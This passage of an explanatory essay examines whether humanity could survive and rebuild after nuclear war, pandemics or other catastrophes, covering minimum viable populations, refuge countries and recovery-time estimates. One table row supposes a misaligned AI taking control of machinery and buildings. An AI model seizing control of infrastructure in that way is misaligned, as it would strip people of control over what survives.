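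In the case where 90% of people die, she assumes the war destroys 55% of the stocks, because about 55% of people live in countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. Temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the north and 5 to 10°C in the south. She expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive by fishing and by farming in the milder places. Unattended nuclear reactors might melt down, but there are only about 440 civilian power reactors, and none is in Australia. She worries more that the survivors might all end up in one region and use leftover weapons on each other.

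If 99.99% of people died, stored food could in theory feed the survivors for decades, so it would spoil before they could eat it all. Rodriguez expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands. She is mainly unsure whether these shocks would be worse than she assumes, and whether groups would avoid each other for fear of infection until each was too small to last. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

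### How few people are enough

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. Other estimates for humans go up to about 40,000, mostly because researchers want different margins of safety. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year space voyage and found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules stopped close relatives from having children together. In 2014 Cameron Smith recommended about 40,000 people for a long voyage, so that the population could recover from a disaster on the way. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates for 212 species of wild animals and plants and found a median of 4,169 individuals.

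Inbreeding is one reason for a minimum. On average, a population loses a share 1 ÷ 2*N* of its genetic diversity in each generation, so after *t* generations it keeps:

(1 − 1 ÷ 2*N*)^*t*

A population's effective size, *N*, is usually well below its headcount because some people have no children and others have many. After ten generations, or about 250 years, a population with an *N* of 10 keeps 60% of its genetic diversity. With an *N* of 50 it keeps 90%, and with an *N* of 500 it keeps 99%.

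A population can survive even a severe bottleneck. Rodriguez cites a genetic study that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The descendants have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. Fewer than 30 mutineers and Polynesians landed on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific in 1790, and by 1856 they had nearly 200 descendants.

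The mutineers also found the remains of an earlier Polynesian settlement on Pitcairn. Its people had depended on trade with other islands and had died or left after that trade stopped. We can easily overestimate a tiny group's chances of survival, because the groups that failed left no descendants to study.

### One town or many camps

Rodriguez tests her conclusions with the earlier formula for independent groups, (1 − *s*)^*k*. If 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 1% chance of surviving, the chance that they all die out is 0.99^80, or 45%. She thinks each group would have at least a 10% chance, which would put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 5,000 or less.

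The formula gives even better results with smaller groups, but only if a camp of ten has the same chance of lasting as a town of 10,000. The table shows the results if smaller groups do worse. In every column, a group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of lasting.

| People per group | Groups | Extinction if size makes no difference | If a tenth of the size means a tenth of the chance | If a tenth of the size means a hundredth |
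|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.03% | 45% | 92% |
| 100 | 8,000 | practically zero | 45% | 99% |

The last column is probably closest to the truth for very small groups. Suppose one adult in 50 can deliver a baby safely, one in 50 can set a broken bone and one in 50 knows how to save seed. A town of 1,000 adults will almost certainly have people with all three skills. In a camp of ten adults, the chance that someone has a given skill is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, and the chance that the camp has all three is 0.6%. If the 1,000 adults were split among 100 such camps, on average fewer than one would have all three skills. A camp with four children has a one in eight chance that they are all boys or all girls.

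Contact between groups would prevent much of the genetic damage from isolation. Conservation biologists' rule of thumb is that one migrant per generation is enough to prevent most of it. If 800,000 people spread evenly across the world's land in camps of ten, each camp would have about 1,860 square kilometres, and its neighbours would be about 43 kilometres away. Rodriguez expects people to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and to use cars until petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after about ten. But if only 8,000 people survived, the camps would be about 430 kilometres apart, and many might never find another.

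Scattering survivors does protect them against a local flood or epidemic. The best arrangement would be several towns of a few thousand people in different regions, close enough to exchange a few settlers but too far apart for one disaster to hit them all.

### What each scenario leaves behind

| Scenario | People | Machinery and buildings | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Mostly in countries that nobody attacked | Wrecked in the countries at war, intact elsewhere | Cold and lost trade |
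| Supereruption | Nearly everyone outside the region, at first | Intact outside the region | Bad harvests |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nearly everyone, at first | Buildings intact, electronics and grids damaged | Restoring power before people run out of water and food |
| Pandemic | Fewer people almost everywhere | Intact but short of staff | Finding people with the right skills |
| Misaligned AI | Unknown | Possibly under the AI's control | The AI would have to stop or break down first |

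Losing people seems to be harder to recover from than losing buildings. In 2016 Fabian Waldinger compared university science departments that lost staff to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output about four times as much as losing 10% of the buildings. The effect of losing scientists also lasted for decades, while the effect of bombing faded.

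About 90% of Hiroshima's buildings burned or collapsed in the atomic bombing, yet trains were running again within about two days, and homes still standing had power within about a month, as Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris. But the rest of Japan could send people and materials. A country that lost its cities in a nuclear war could recover like this only if other countries were still able and willing to help.

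After a pandemic, the survivors would inherit more equipment than they could use. If 1% of people in every region survived, there would still be thousands of chemists and doctors, though perhaps not where they were needed. Rodriguez expects whole occupations to disappear only if about 99.99% of people died. Engineers would have to abandon most dams, refineries and power stations and move to the few they could staff. They could then take spare parts from the abandoned ones.

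### Islands and other refuges

A few studies have looked for countries where civilisation might survive if it failed elsewhere. In 2021 Nick King and Aled Jones started with 20 countries that seemed likely to cope well with climate change. They compared farmland per person, domestic energy supplies and how easily each country could control its borders. They rated New Zealand highest and also shortlisted Iceland, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia, particularly Tasmania.

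The best refuge depends on the catastrophe. The United Kingdom would be a poor refuge from nuclear war because it would be a target. In 2020 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island countries as refuges from an extreme pandemic, using features such as population, remoteness, food and energy supplies, and political stability. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. Their later study of nuclear winter compared 38 island countries on 13 factors. Australia again did well because it produces large surpluses of food and energy, but its military ties to the United States make it more likely than New Zealand to be attacked.

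Wilson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that New Zealand's food exports contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat. If a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61%, the remaining output of those exported foods could still feed the population one and a half times over. But farmers would need diesel to produce and transport the food, and the country's only oil refinery closed in 2022. New Zealand also imports nearly all its medicines and most of its machinery.

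Purpose-built shelters would matter in fewer cases. Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that they would probably add little to the protection that submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide. A shelter prevents extinction only if the catastrophe kills everyone outside and then eases enough for the people inside to come out and farm. An engineered pathogen is the most plausible example. Even then, the shelter would need to hold a few hundred people, or survivors from several shelters would have to find each other afterwards.

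### Fuel and metal

Pessimists worry that we have used up the coal, oil and ore that are easiest to reach, so survivors couldn't repeat the Industrial Revolution. Rodriguez's main reply is that plenty of coal remains near the surface. The North Antelope Rochelle open-pit mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. But miners there use enormous machines to strip away the rock and soil above the coal, and survivors with shovels would reach it much more slowly. They could also make charcoal from wood, as Brazil's iron industry does, if they had enough forest.

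Metal is less of a problem, because most of what we have mined is still in cities. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel. If 82 million people survived, that would be about 370 tonnes each, though some of it would rust. Copper may be easier to get than before, because the wire in abandoned buildings is almost pure, while the ore now mined is less than 1% copper.

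A shortage of manufactured fertiliser would limit harvests more than it would prevent farming. People can get nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and phosphorus from crushed bones. Rodriguez thinks survivors who used these well, rotated their crops and had simple machinery could match British farming after its agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could feed five other people. Some of those people could make tools, teach or look after the sick.

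### Skills that people could lose

Small populations can lose skills because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large population, a few pupils do better than the teacher and the skill survives, but a small population may have no such pupil. Researchers call this the Tasmanian effect because Tasmanians seem to have lost several technologies after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though other researchers dispute that small population size explains the loss. People on the Torres Islands of Vanuatu also lost the ability to build seagoing canoes.

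Books should help survivors rebuild. In a draft on long-term recovery, Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, of which 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. In the interview, she gave a much lower total of about 120,000 libraries, but even a few thousand would contain most of the basic science that survivors needed. Printing presses are harder to replace, and without them people would have to copy decaying books by hand.

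A book or a surviving example isn't always enough to recover a lost technology. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for well over a thousand years before anyone matched the material. But people who badly want something often find a way to make it. During the Bosnian War of the 1990s, civilians put car alternators in rivers to generate electricity. After the palace states of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries and then adopted a better script from the Phoenicians. Survivors could therefore plausibly lose a skill for centuries, but it is harder to imagine them losing it for good if people elsewhere still have it.

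### How long recovery might take

Rodriguez wrote her draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, in 2019–20 and published it in 2022 with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She assumed the survivors would go back to hunting and gathering.

Rodriguez expects farming to return within years, because people invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age. Industrialisation is harder to predict, since it happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez puts the average wait between farming and industry at 10,000 years, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much faster or slower rebuilding would be.

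| Factor | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low ends gives 2.7, and multiplying the high ends gives 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these two numbers gives her best guess for recovery, about 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

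Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, a factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would run at between half and nine times the original speed, and her best guess for the recovery time would become 1,100 to 18,000 years.

Survivors would then have to recover before a natural disaster wiped them out. If recovery takes *T* years on average and natural disasters would wipe us out once in *E* years on average, the chance that recovery comes first is about 1 ÷ (1 + *T* ÷ *E*). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that *E* is probably more than 870,000 years, judging by how long our genus, *Homo*, has existed. If *T* is 33,000 and *E* is 870,000, the chance of recovery is 96%, close to Rodriguez's figure of 97%. This estimate is more reassuring about humans as a whole than about any one population, since every species in the genus except ours has died out.

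80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* cites one researcher's overall estimate that civilisation would have a 90% to 97% chance of eventually recovering from a nuclear winter that killed 90% to 99.99% of people. It adds that this could all be mistaken because there has been so little research.

The population would recover faster than technology. At 1% growth a year, a population that had lost 99.999% of its people would return to its old size in about 1,200 years. But birth rates might not rise, which is a serious problem in the countries that look like good refuges. Australian women now have about 1.5 children each on average, so without immigration the country's population would eventually shrink. A poorer society with less contraception would probably have more children, but nobody has seen a rich country go through such a collapse.

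### A second catastrophe

Survivors would be more vulnerable than we are to another disaster. Supereruptions occur every 17,000 years on average, so the chance of one during a century of weakness is about 0.6%, rising to 5.7% over 1,000 years. Natural disasters are therefore a minor worry unless recovery takes thousands of years.

Disasters connected to the original one are more worrying. Seth Baum and colleagues described an example in 2013, in which governments are cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere from aircraft, and a war or pandemic stops the flights. The particles fall out within a few years and the warming they had masked returns quickly, just as people are trying to re-establish farms.

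Ordinary climate change could have a similar effect over a longer period. It is the main reason Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft. Burning enough fossil fuel before a collapse could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors who rebuilt with coal would add to the warming.

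Civilisation could also recover and then collapse again for the same reasons. If each recovery had a 95% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60% (0.95^10). Each recovery would use up more of the accessible coal, so later ones would probably be less likely to succeed.

### War and political values

A society could rebuild its factories and still be much worse than ours. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was far from inevitable. If he is right, a rebuilt industrial civilisation might keep slaves or have no elections. Rodriguez is more hopeful, because many institutions have outlasted the buildings that housed them. But harsh institutions can last too, and armed groups that had won fights over food would have an early advantage.

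Similarly, Shulman thinks most of the long-term danger of nuclear war comes from its effects on politics and on other weapons, not from the chance that it kills everyone directly. An all-out war would make states more likely to release the pandemic weapons discussed earlier and would disrupt the defences against them. It could also end the international co-operation needed to control later dangers. He fears that if the war ruined both NATO and Russia, an authoritarian government might develop very powerful AI without serious rivals and use it to stay in power permanently.

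A nuclear war could make a later catastrophe more likely even without a severe nuclear winter or the collapse of civilisation, for example if 5 billion people survived in working countries. Critics reply that few researchers have studied how much would change if an authoritarian government developed AI first. Permanent dictatorship could also arise without a war.

Estimates of the long-term damage vary widely. A commenter under *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* cites two models by David Denkenberger and colleagues, in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future by 24% and 7%. The commenter thinks both figures are too high, but still expects such a war to raise the later risk of extinction significantly. Shulman's argument is a convincing reason not to judge nuclear war only by its direct extinction risk, but it gives little basis for choosing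 between 24%, 7% and something much smaller.

### The uncertainties that matter most

The biggest uncertainty about extinction is how quickly a group's chances of survival fall as it gets smaller. This hardly matters if millions of people survive the catastrophe, but it could decide the outcome if only tens of thousands do. Historians and archaeologists could collect records of isolated settlements of different sizes, including those that vanished, and work out how often settlements of each size failed and why.

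Civilisation's recovery depends more on whether at least one large region could keep an industrial economy running without imports. Australia has 27 million people, coal, iron ore, steelworks and universities. If it could keep making tractors, simple medicines and electrical equipment, survivors would start with roughly mid-twentieth-century technology, and Rodriguez's calculation, which assumes they start from hunting and gathering, would be far too pessimistic.

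Nobody knows whether Australia could rebuild without imports. Its government could learn a lot by asking local firms to make small batches of a few essential products, such as insulin, tyres and water-treatment chemicals, using only Australian materials, parts and machines. This would show which parts the country needs to store, or learn to make, before a catastrophe.
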